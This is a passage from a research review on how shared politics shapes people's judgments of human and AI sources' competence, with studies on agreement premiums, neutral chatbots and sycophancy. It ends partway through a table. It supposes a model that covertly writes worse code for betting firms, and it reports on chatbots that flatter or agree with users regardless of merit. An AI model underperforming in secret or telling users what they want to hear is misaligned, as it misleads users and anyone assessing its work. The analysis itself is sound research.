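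An observer with perfect memory could still prefer the like-minded guesser, but only if they started with a very strong prejudice. Even someone who began 98.5% sure that the like-minded source was skilled, and 98.5% sure that the other was guessing, would end up thinking the two were equally likely to be skilled.

Participants did not know that 80% and 50% were the only possible accuracy rates, and a less rigid assumption makes the case less extreme. Suppose they expected like-minded sources to get 70% of the shapes right and other sources 50%. To judge the like-minded guesser as competent as the accurate source, they would have to give those expectations as much weight as 30 observed trials, but they had seen only 20. The ratings are still hard to justify for anyone who remembered the whole record.

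Participants probably didn't remember each source's record. The learning stage had 160 trials in eight blocks, with shapes and political statements mixed together, and each source appeared in two of the blocks. Marks and colleagues showed a source's answer for one second and the feedback for two. Participants rated the sources only afterwards and saw no running tally. In Boorman and colleagues' experiment, a forecaster's past results affected bets less and less over the next five trials with that forecaster.

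A participant who remembered only the last ten shapes with each source would typically recall eight correct answers against five, which favours the accurate source by 64 to 1. With five remembered shapes, the average advantage falls to 8 to 1, and a moderate prejudice is enough to cancel it. Someone who started out 74% sure that the like-minded source was skilled, and 74% sure that the other was guessing, would then judge the two sources equally competent.

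Forgetting alone cannot create an agreement premium, though. If participants had only forgotten which sources were right about what, their ratings of all four would have moved towards the same middling score. Something else must have favoured the like-minded sources. Participants may already have believed that people who share their politics are generally cleverer, or they may have remembered like-minded sources' successes better than their failures. They may also have mistaken how often a source agreed with them for how often it was right. The first is an inference from a doubtful belief and the other two are errors of memory, but all three would produce similar ratings.

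Showing people a simpler record might correct much of the error. Zhang and Rand's participants did revise their opinion of the other party's voters, and they had been given a total instead of having to compile one from memory.

### Who counts as an expert

Outside the laboratory, people often have no track record to go on and must judge an expert by credentials and conclusions. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, studied how values affect that judgment. "Cultural cognition" is their term for people's tendency to form beliefs about risks that suit their values. In their experiment, Americans read about fictional scientists with excellent credentials who took one side or the other on global warming, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns.

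When the scientist said that humans are dangerously warming the planet, 88% of participants with egalitarian and communal values accepted him as a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert", compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When a scientist with the same credentials doubted the danger, the second group was more willing than the first to call him an expert. Because the question combined trust with knowledge, some participants who rejected him may have thought he was competent but biased.

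Kahan and colleagues took the pattern as evidence that values shape whom people recognise as an expert. But the reasoning in the table could also produce it. Someone who is fairly sure that the danger is exaggerated has reason to think less of a scientist who says the danger is real, even without wanting to.

Inference alone can explain a rater's refusal to recognise a well-credentialed scientist as an expert, but only if the rater is extremely confident about a disputed scientific question. Suppose the rater begins 90% sure that the scientist is skilled, where skilled still means right 80% of the time. If the rater is 90% sure of their own view, one disagreement lowers their confidence in the scientist's skill only to 82%, and the scientist still looks like an expert. But if the rater is 99% sure of their own view and thinks a true expert would be right 99% of the time, one disagreement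 lowers it to 26%.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), generalise the objection. In many experiments, researchers give two groups the same study with opposite conclusions, or the same policy with different party labels, and attribute the difference in ratings to motivation. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what readers already believe, and changing the party label changes what they know about who supports the policy. Either change could affect the ratings of readers who have no stake in the answer.

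Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show mathematically how a small bias can grow into strong partisan trust without any further motivated reasoning. People in their model never learn the truth directly. They judge a source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be free of political bias. In the simplest version, their trust settles at

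trust = source's accuracy + (rater's bias × source's bias) / rater's accuracy

Accuracy is the correlation between a person's or source's conclusions and the truth. Bias is the correlation between those conclusions and one political side's position, and it is positive for conservative bias and negative for liberal bias.

Suppose a conservative rater's reasoning is poor (accuracy 0.2) and slightly slanted (bias 0.1). The rater would trust a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.6. A conservative source with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 would get 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7) / 0.2, or 0.65, so the rater would prefer the less accurate source. A liberal rater with the opposite slant would trust the conservative source at −0.05, slightly below the 0 that a useless source would get.

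Dividing by the rater's accuracy produces these large gaps. People who know their own judgment is poor expect even an excellent source to match it only loosely, so they treat a slight match as impressive. If the conservative rater's accuracy were 0.8, the conservative source would score only 0.39.

Gentzkow and colleagues' model assumes the initial bias and doesn't explain where it comes from. They name motivated reasoning as one possible origin. Another is ordinary experience, since someone who went to a good public school may find it easier to think of the benefits of teachers' unions than of the costs. The model therefore shows that motivation needn't operate every time a person judges a source, but motivation may still have produced the initial bias. The model also doesn't fit the shape task, where participants saw the right answers. It applies better to a user who asks a chatbot about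 immigration and can check the reply only against their own opinions.

If Kahan is right that people dismiss experts whose conclusions offend their values, telling the public that scientists agree should push the two sides further apart. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, argues that this prediction has largely failed. Reports of a consensus might still persuade people who reject a lone scientist, because it is harder to believe that a whole profession is wrong.

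### Experiments that can separate motive from inference

One solution is to make agreement uninformative. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler, published in 2024, that does this. Participants first gave an estimate they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true value was higher or lower, from a source that might or might not be reliable. Since they considered both directions equally likely, neither message was evidence about whether the source was reliable. They were like the rater in the top row of the table, who is 50% sure and should give no credit for agreement. Yet they tended to trust messages that matched what they wanted to be true, which is hard to explain without a motive.

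Little and Nunnari designed another test, based on the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the facts come in, but a motivated reasoner may not, because learning which side to favour can change how they interpret later information.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants evaluated real ballot propositions from American states. They learned which party's politicians had endorsed a proposition either before or after they read reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice as much influence on how they intended to vote as a reason in favour did. Participants also found reasons more persuasive when these fitted the endorsement. Researchers have often taken such results as signs of motivated reasoning, but the endorsement had no more effect when it came before the reasons than when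 it came after, and Little and Nunnari found no sign that it changed how people processed them.

The second study replaced the endorsements with a task in which participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposition if they had to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%, so knowing what they would have to argue seems to have changed how they read the information.

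Together, these studies suggest that a party label influences people mostly by giving them information, and that having to defend a position is more likely to distort how they read. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) provides some support for this view of party labels. Tappin and Mckay found that details about a policy weaken their influence, while thinking harder does not do so by itself. People seem to rely on the label when they lack better information.

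A similar experiment could test ratings of AI. Half of the raters would see the chatbot's answer on gun laws before reading its budget summary, and half would see it after reading the summary but before scoring it. If the agreement premium is larger when the opinion comes first, the opinion is changing how raters read the summary. An equal premium in both orders could mean either that raters consistently infer competence from the chatbot's politics or that liking the chatbot raises whatever score they were about to give. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could show raters a complete record of the chatbot's accuracy beside the summary. The longer the record, the less a rater's prior belief about like-minded chatbots should matter, so a premium that did not shrink as the record grew would point to a halo effect.

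Someone who has just argued with a chatbot about gun laws may also be a worse judge of its summary than someone who has only read its opinion. This is a guess, because Little and Nunnari's participants argued about ballot propositions, and not with an AI.

### Whether moral agreement is evidence of skill

The calculations so far concern questions with a right answer that the rater might know, but moral and political agreement is often about what people ought to value. In *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that people can reasonably trust members of their own party more on political matters. People choose a party partly because of their values, so someone in my party probably answers many moral questions as I do. If I think my own answers are good, I have reason to think this person judges such questions well. Political reports also depend on moral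 judgment, for instance about which facts matter enough to mention, so I can reasonably trust this person's reports more.

The argument has the same form and the same weakness as the calculation for a rater who is 90% sure. It depends on how confident I'm entitled to be in my own moral views, and my opponents can use it to justify trusting one another. The agreement may also not be independent, since many people take a whole set of positions from their party. Hrishikesh Joshi, another philosopher, makes a related point in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020). Opinions on guns, abortion and taxes tend to fall into two sets, although the right answer to one question implies little about the others. Partisans who think their side is right about all of them need a reason to believe it is more reliable in general, and Joshi doubts they have one.

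Even if Rini is right, the argument applies only to tasks that call for moral judgment. It could justify some extra trust in a like-minded chatbot's list of the week's most important events, but it gives no reason to expect the same chatbot to be better at classifying shapes or adding up a utility's debts.

But facts that look irrelevant can become relevant in combination. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), gives the example of a murder mystery. Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, which isn't enough to connect her with a man's insurance fraud. If Peacock then learned that Scarlett had left the victim's house on the evening of the murder, the three facts together would strongly suggest that Scarlett was part of the fraud. Someone who withholds the last fact to stop Peacock from blaming Scarlett for the murder also prevents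 Peacock from discovering the fraud. Joshi calls such side effects "epistemic spillovers", and notes that Marks and colleagues use the phrase for something else.

A rater's knowledge of a chatbot can work in the same way. Suppose a rater has caught the chatbot misquoting crime figures to support stricter gun laws, and then learns that it also favours higher public spending. The rater has a good reason to check its budget summary for mistakes that favour higher spending. A rater who supports both policies and noticed the same misquotations has the same reason, because the inference depends on the chatbot's values and record, not on whether the rater shares those values. If a rater would no longer draw an inference after changing their own political views, the inference probably rests on agreement alone.

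### When an AI's values affect its work

An AI's values could also change the quality of its work. Suppose a model is averse to gambling and writes worse code for betting companies without saying so. On matched tasks, its code might meet 60% of the requirements when the request mentions a betting company and 80% when it mentions a bookshop.

A rater who knew about this aversion would be right to expect worse code for betting companies, whether or not they shared the aversion. A rater who disapproves of gambling and one who enjoys it would both receive the weaker code and should give it the same score. Both should also hesitate to treat that score as a measure of the model's ability, since the model does better on matched work for a bookshop.

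Shared values could still affect ratings indirectly, through the tasks people choose. A user who never asked for work on gambling would see the model meet 80% of the requirements, while one who asked for it half the time would see 70%. The first user would be more likely to share the model's values, and would rate it higher because it had done better work for them. This would be true halo, and researchers surveying users could easily mistake it for an agreement premium unless they gave everyone the same tasks.

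The rater's inference also applies only to tasks that the aversion affects. If an AI writes worse code for betting companies, the rater has no reason to expect it to write a worse summary of a water utility's budget.

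## How users rate AI systems that hold opinions like their own

People rate a chatbot as more competent after it has taken their side in a debate. The most direct evidence comes from *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), in which 1,000 British adults discussed a policy question with a chatbot and then rated it.

These participants rated how well the chatbot had debated the question on which they agreed or disagreed with it, so the effect of agreement on their ratings is a *same-topic effect*. An *unrelated-task effect* would be an opponent of stricter gun laws rating a chatbot's budget summary lower because of its views on guns. Marks and colleagues found an unrelated-task effect when people rated what they believed were other people. A same-topic effect is easier to defend as a reasonable inference.

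### A five-minute debate

Eder and colleagues recruited a sample representative of the UK population and gave each participant one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Participants first rated their agreement with four statements about the topic, then discussed it for three to five minutes with GPT-5-chat-latest, an OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the model, at random, to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the chatbot was intelligent, capable and effective, and these three ratings made up the competence score.

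The researchers chose the chatbot's stance at random, so supporters and opponents of each proposal were equally likely to get a chatbot that agreed with them. One side rating chatbots more harshly overall therefore can't explain the result.

Participants who supported the proposal more strongly rated the chatbot as more competent when it argued for the proposal (r = 0.23) and less competent when it argued against it (r = −0.20). Eder and colleagues call these figures correlations, but they list the same numbers as slopes in their regression results, which lets us calculate the effect in points. If opinions run from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour), a moderate supporter (1) would give the agreeing chatbot about 4.1 and the disagreeing one about 3.7. A moderate opponent (−1) would give them about 4.1 and 3.6 respectively.

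The gap is a little over 0.4 points, which is about 0.4 standard deviations and roughly 11% of the scale's range. The premiums in the shape task were similar, at 12.5 and 9.5 points out of 100, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments defined agreement differently.

Agreement had a small influence on any one person's rating. The chatbot's stance, the participant's opinion and the match between them together explained about 4% of the variation in competence scores, so a single low score is very weak evidence that the rater disagreed with the chatbot.

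Having a similar personality to the chatbot did not have the same effect. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot as equally competent, and introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. In an analysis that put both kinds of match on a common scale, the coefficient was 0.19 for shared opinions and −0.06 for shared personality. Some kinds of similarity therefore don't seem to improve people's ratings of a chatbot.

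Agreement raised the other ratings too. For the same moderate supporters and opponents, the gap was about half a point for trust, warmth and persuasiveness, and 0.36 for satisfaction. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove there was one. Participants could have thought the chatbot's arguments were better, and liked and trusted it more for that reason.

The arguments also differed between participants. In one sample conversation about hate speech, the agreeing chatbot began its replies with words such as "Exactly!" and "Absolutely!", while in another the opposing chatbot challenged each of the participant's points. The agreeing chatbot was also playing an extrovert, which may explain some of the enthusiasm. The gap of 0.4 points may therefore reflect both shared opinions and encouragement, and perhaps a real difference in how well the chatbot argued each side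 to each participant. The researchers had fixed the chatbot's stance in advance, though, so it wasn't changing its position to please anyone.

### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

Participants answered the four opinion questions again after the debate, so their ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness can be compared with how much their opinions changed. Those who agreed with the chatbot rated it as more persuasive, but those who disagreed with it changed their opinions more. The regression results imply that a chatbot arguing for a proposal moved moderate opponents 0.38 points towards the proposal and did not move moderate supporters. A chatbot arguing against the proposal moved supporters 0.32 points and opponents 0.11.

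Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees with its users. Another possible explanation is *regression to the mean*, in which people who give a fairly strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. If the chatbots moved everyone about 0.2 points in the direction they argued, and answers also drifted 0.1 to 0.2 points towards the middle, opponents of the chatbot's position would appear to move 0.3 to 0.4 points and supporters 0 to 0.1. This is almost exactly what happened. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study had no comparison group to show how far answers drift without one.

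Other experiments have had mixed results on whom chatbots persuade. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants moved towards the bias of the language model they had talked to, whatever their own party. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found more resistance in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Their 336 participants discussed American defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. A third of conservatives hardened their position after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did over half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured increases. Wise and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it covered only one issue.

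Participants who agreed with Eder and colleagues' chatbots rated them half a point more persuasive, even if the chatbots were equally persuasive to everyone. Persuasiveness can be partly measured without these ratings, by how much participants changed their opinions. But "persuasive" is ambiguous. A participant who already supported higher taxes might have meant that the chatbot would convince a reasonable person, and the change in that participant's own opinion is little evidence of whether it would.

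### A warning about the chatbot's politics

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) kept the chatbot's instructions the same and changed only what people believed about its politics. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of one of these beliefs in a three-round conversation.

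Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw no message, and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The other two read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of those two also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

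Among participants who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the warning that included Altman, it fell by only 0.86, so the warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% with no message and 22.1% with this warning. The shorter partisan warning cut persuasion by 23%. The general warning made almost no difference, which suggests that participants reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was biased against their own side more than to the idea that it was biased at all.

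The participants who read about Altman also rated ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and it had in fact persuaded them less. Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell less, by 0.10 standard deviations. In the transcripts, participants who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive. The warning seems to have led them to look for objections to what ChatGPT told them, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

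Some caution is reasonable after learning that a system's training data is slanted, but an argument that goes against the system's supposed bias should be more credible. For example, a Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should find its argument against rent control more credible. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the effect persisted after they accounted for whether the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. Careful adjustment for bias would hardly explain this, although some participants may not have known which party their belief was associated with.

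No participant read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. The 28% penalty therefore reflects expected disagreement, and the experiment can't show whether expected agreement would have made ChatGPT more persuasive than usual. The experiment also measured changes in belief, which depend on trust in the speaker as well as the speaker's skill.

### Trust, reliance and apparent objectivity

Most other research on shared politics and AI has measured trust or reliance. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five studies of trust with 3,293 participants in the United States and Germany. Both conservatives and liberals trusted chatbots more when the chatbot's ideology matched their own. In two of the experiments, the researchers directly varied how similar the chatbot's ideology seemed to the participant's, and greater similarity increased trust and the intention to use the chatbot.

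In the last of the five studies, participants made a real decision about donating money. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbot's recommendation influenced donations among participants who were unfamiliar with the charity. This fits the evidence that people rely on simple cues when they lack better information. The result shows that a chatbot can affect real donations, but not whether participants considered it a good judge of charities.

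In *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, Messer (2025) studied people's acceptance of and reliance on generative AI in three experiments with 513 participants. People who thought the politics of AI-generated text or images matched their own were more willing to give the AI access to sensitive functions on their phones and to see AI used for approving loans and moderating social media. However, participants judged the match themselves, so the influence may partly run the other way. Someone who likes an AI's output for another reason may see its politics as closer to their own.

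The loan and phone results are this research's closest evidence of an effect on unrelated tasks, since neither task requires the AI to discuss politics. But the results concern reliance, and people can have reasons not to rely on a system they consider capable. Someone who thinks an AI is prejudiced against people like them might reasonably fear that it would turn down their loan application, even if it was good at predicting who would repay. Letting an AI access one's phone depends even more on trusting its intentions.

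Messer suggests that the results occur because people see a like-minded AI as more objective. *Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports this explanation. In its first experiment, 483 participants talked to an AI assistant that either shared their views on politics, race or gender or presented itself as neutral. They considered the like-minded assistant significantly more objective than the neutral one. In the statistical analysis, this difference fully accounted for their greater willingness to let it make decisions.

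Gentzkow and colleagues' model may explain why people find an assistant that shares their opinions more objective than one without opinions. In the model, people who believe their own reasoning is free of political bias see a source that agrees with them as unbiased, and may suspect a neutral source of leaning the other way. Objectivity isn't the same as competence, but people can easily confuse the two in a task such as summarising the news, because slant also makes a summary worse.

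Participants occasionally connect an AI's politics with its ability in their remarks. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), people talked to language models about the American presidential candidates. Of the 58 initial Trump supporters whose support fell, only two came to think less favourably of AI. The 32 whose support held steady or grew reported a less favourable view of AI afterwards. One participant who had talked to GPT-4 called current models "obviously so incapable of critical thinking or hiding their biases". This person was judging a political conversation, so even here the effect is on the topic they had discussed. The comparison between the two groups also proves little, because people who already disliked AI may have been harder to persuade.

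### Party, position and reasons

An AI can share a user's party, their position on an issue, or their reasons for holding it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied the first two separately. Each of their 1,983 American participants chose a political issue and discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

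Participants were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Satisfaction was 0.28 points lower when the chatbot agreed but belonged to the other party, 0.80 points lower when it belonged to their own party but disagreed, and 0.71 points lower when it belonged to the other party and disagreed. Disagreement on the issue therefore mattered much more than the party label, and sharing a party did not raise satisfaction with a chatbot that disagreed.

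Satisfaction is a poor measure of competence, since a user can dislike arguing with a chatbot because it argues well. But if competence ratings follow the same pattern as satisfaction, researchers who tell participants only which party a chatbot supports may find a smaller effect than those who let participants hear its opinions.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated an adviser's reasons from its recommendation. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma might be whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. For a user who puts family first, one adviser would recommend family time because being present matters. Another would recommend it because turning down the promotion leaves the user free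 to take a bigger offer later. The third would recommend the promotion because the extra income would help support the family.

When choosing which adviser to ask, participants picked the one with their values and the opposite recommendation 40% of the time. They chose it about 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their recommendation, and 8 points more often than the one that shared both. People may want advice that starts from what they care about and still tells them something new. If so, shared values can attract users to an AI even when it disagrees with them about what to do.

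However, the experiment's definition of agreement has a weakness. Park and colleagues set up the advisers using the decision that a participant's values favoured, which they inferred from the questionnaire, rather than the participant's own decision. Some people may have chosen the adviser with the "opposite" recommendation because they agreed with it.

The preference also weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. Their choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that matched on both, and no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share of participants who rejected all three rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting one act on their behalf. Since the dilemmas had no right answers, the experiment could not test whether participants were choosing the more competent adviser.

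### The appeal of neutral chatbots

Other research suggests that many users prefer an AI that takes no side. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, and collected about 180,000 assessments. Participants, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that developers can prompt many models to take a more neutral stance, and that more users trust the result.

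This seems to conflict with *Artificial Ideologies*, where people preferred a like-minded assistant to a neutral one in some respects, but both can be true if the best single model for everyone differs from the best model for each user. Suppose people rate a like-minded chatbot 8 out of 10, a neutral one 7.5 and an opposed one 6 (these numbers are invented). If half the users are liberal and half conservative, a liberal chatbot averages 7 and a neutral one 7.5. A company that offers everyone the same model would get higher ratings with the neutral one, while a company that adapts its model to each user has a reason to make it share that user's views.

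In this example, the penalty for disagreement (1.5 points) is larger than the gain from agreement (0.5). Alabrese and colleagues found that kind of imbalance when people rated scientists. It is unclear whether it also holds when people rate the competence of AI systems. Eder and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so their gap of 0.4 points could be a gain from agreement, a penalty for disagreement, or both.

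Users can also trust a chatbot because it seems neutral, even when its accuracy does not justify that trust. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, a PsyPost article, describes Infobot, an experimental chatbot that showed users eight headlines about climate change. Four supported climate action and reflected mainstream science, while the other four gave alternative views, including the claim that climate change is a hoax. When the evidence favours one side, a balanced selection can mislead users who trust the chatbot because it presents both.

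### Unrelated tasks

No published study appears to have varied an AI's values and measured its accuracy on an unrelated task. Without one, there is no direct evidence that people who share an AI's politics overrate its code, arithmetic or budget summaries.

The closest experiment is in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (2026), by He, Horne and Nevo, who built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, four true and four false, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headlines again.

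In the first study, 412 participants used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in that headline rose by an average of 0.93 points, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. The chatbot's politics made little difference. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when a like-minded chatbot had checked them, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. A chatbot that seemed politically distant was noticeably less effective only for true headlines that were also distant from the participant's politics.

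Participants also followed mistaken verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Most people evidently couldn't tell when the chatbot was wrong, which would make it hard for them to judge its competence.

Politics mattered far more when people could choose their chatbot. In a second study, 293 participants picked one of two chatbots to check all eight headlines. They first saw examples of the outlets each would search, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. Most moderates (75.4%) also chose the left-leaning one, so some liberals may have chosen it for reasons other than agreement.

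The two studies suggest that people prefer a like-minded chatbot but will accept answers from one with different views when they have to use it. However, He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines, whereas Marks and colleagues asked for ratings of skill. The headlines were also political, so a chatbot's slant was relevant to the task.

The two chatbots also differed too little in accuracy to show whether people would accept worse work from a like-minded system. Each judged 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the study and on whether the headlines were true. The accurate and random sources in the shape task differed much more in accuracy.

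Researchers could easily test this directly by repeating the shape task and telling participants that the sources are AI systems instead of people. If participants still rated a like-minded guesser above an accurate system with different politics, that would show that shared politics affects how people judge an AI's competence at an unrelated task.

The effect might be smaller for AI systems than for people. Boorman and colleagues did not detect that participants gave algorithms extra credit for correct predictions that matched the participants' own views, and He and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume machines are objective. The effect could also be larger. Users know that one company trained the same chatbot to discuss gun laws and to summarise budgets, so they may take an answer they consider foolish on one subject as a sign of poor training on the other. Few people would reason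 that way about an accountant who votes differently from them.

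## How users rate AI systems that adjust to agree with them

Eder and colleagues fixed their chatbot's stance before each debate, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others. But many commercial chatbots tend to adopt whatever opinion the user expresses. This is a form of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user whether or not this is warranted. A sycophantic chatbot can get an agreement premium from every user, while one with stable left-wing views can get it only from left-wing users.

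In the earlier invented example, a neutral chatbot averaged 7.5 out of 10. A liberal chatbot averaged 7, with liberals rating it 8 and conservatives 6. A chatbot that tells all users what they already think would average 8 without doing any better work. An analyst could detect the effect of agreement on the liberal chatbot's ratings from the two-point gap between the groups, but could not detect it this way for the sycophantic chatbot, because both groups would give it the same score.

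Sycophancy also means that agreement is no evidence of skill. If a rater is 90% sure of each answer and an independent source gives the same answer ten times in a row, Bayes' rule favours skill over guessing by about 50 to 1. But a chatbot that repeats the user's opinion will agree every time whether it is skilled or not, so its agreement should not change the odds. Users who don't realise that the chatbot is adjusting its answers will overrate it even if their reasoning is otherwise sound.

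### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that affirm users' actions as well as their beliefs. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the chatbot might reply that they did what was right for them, which flatters the user while contradicting what they wrote. The researchers tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

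The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such cases and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

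Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint covers two of these experiments. In both, participants rated affirming responses 9% higher in quality than critical ones, and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. The published version adds an experiment and reports a 9% to 15% increase for quality and, again, 13% for reuse. These percentages are relative to the average rating in the critical group. In the live chats, the quality difference was 0.46 points on a 1-to-7 scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), or about 8% of the scale's range.

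In the second experiment, participants read the same replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Affirmation raised quality ratings by 0.90 points, compared with 0.64 for believing that the writer was human. The first experiment compared a warm, informal style with a machine-like one. Style had no reliable effect on rated quality, so participants seem to have responded more to the verdict than to the tone.

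Response quality is close to competence because it concerns the work itself. On a trust questionnaire, participants also rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model was, and these ratings formed a "performance trust" score. Affirmation raised this score by 6% to 8% in the preprint's imagined cases and live chats. Only "capable" is clearly about competence, and the increase may have come partly or wholly from the other three ratings. Affirmation also raised moral trust, which covers traits such as integrity and goodwill, by 6% to 9%. A halo effect would produce similar increases in both kinds of trust.

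However, the experiments did not hold actual performance constant, because the two groups received different advice. In the imagined cases, participants did not know the forum's verdict and preferred the reply that contradicted it. If the forum was right, they rated the worse advice higher. The live chats are harder to interpret because the critical model had instructions to condemn every user, and any who had behaved well had good reason to rate its advice as poor.

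Like Eder and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, in their case because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't tell whether affirmation raised ratings, condemnation lowered them, or both.

### Which chatbots seem biased

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on agreement about politics, with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered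 abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants preferred the validating chatbots and chose to interact with them. They also considered these chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. The researchers' instructions had slanted the replies of both kinds of chatbot, so participants noticed the slant only when it went against them. Gentzkow and colleagues' model predicts this mistake.

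These results are about enjoyment, choice and perceived bias, not competence. But a user who mistakes a balanced summary for a slanted one might also rate it lower on competence.

The third experiment separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated the view or disagreed with it. One-sided facts did the most to make opinions more extreme and more certain, but participants' enjoyment depended on validation. Because a chatbot can please users without telling them anything about the subject, high satisfaction is poor evidence that it has informed them.

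Cheng and colleagues' participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the affirming model as for the critical one. This may differ from Rathje and colleagues' finding because their participants judged bias directly, whereas Cheng and colleagues counted words in open-ended comments. Another possible reason is that people suspect bias more readily when a chatbot disputes their politics than when it criticises how they treated a friend.

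### More agreement than usual

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether the most sycophantic chatbot gets the highest ratings, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first, remain respectful, and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They gave two sycophantic versions mild or strong instructions to agree and validate, and gave the baseline no such instructions.

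The researchers first gave all four versions an ordinary test of general knowledge. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model and argued for a wrong or alternative answer. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions and then rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how much higher each version scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

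| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
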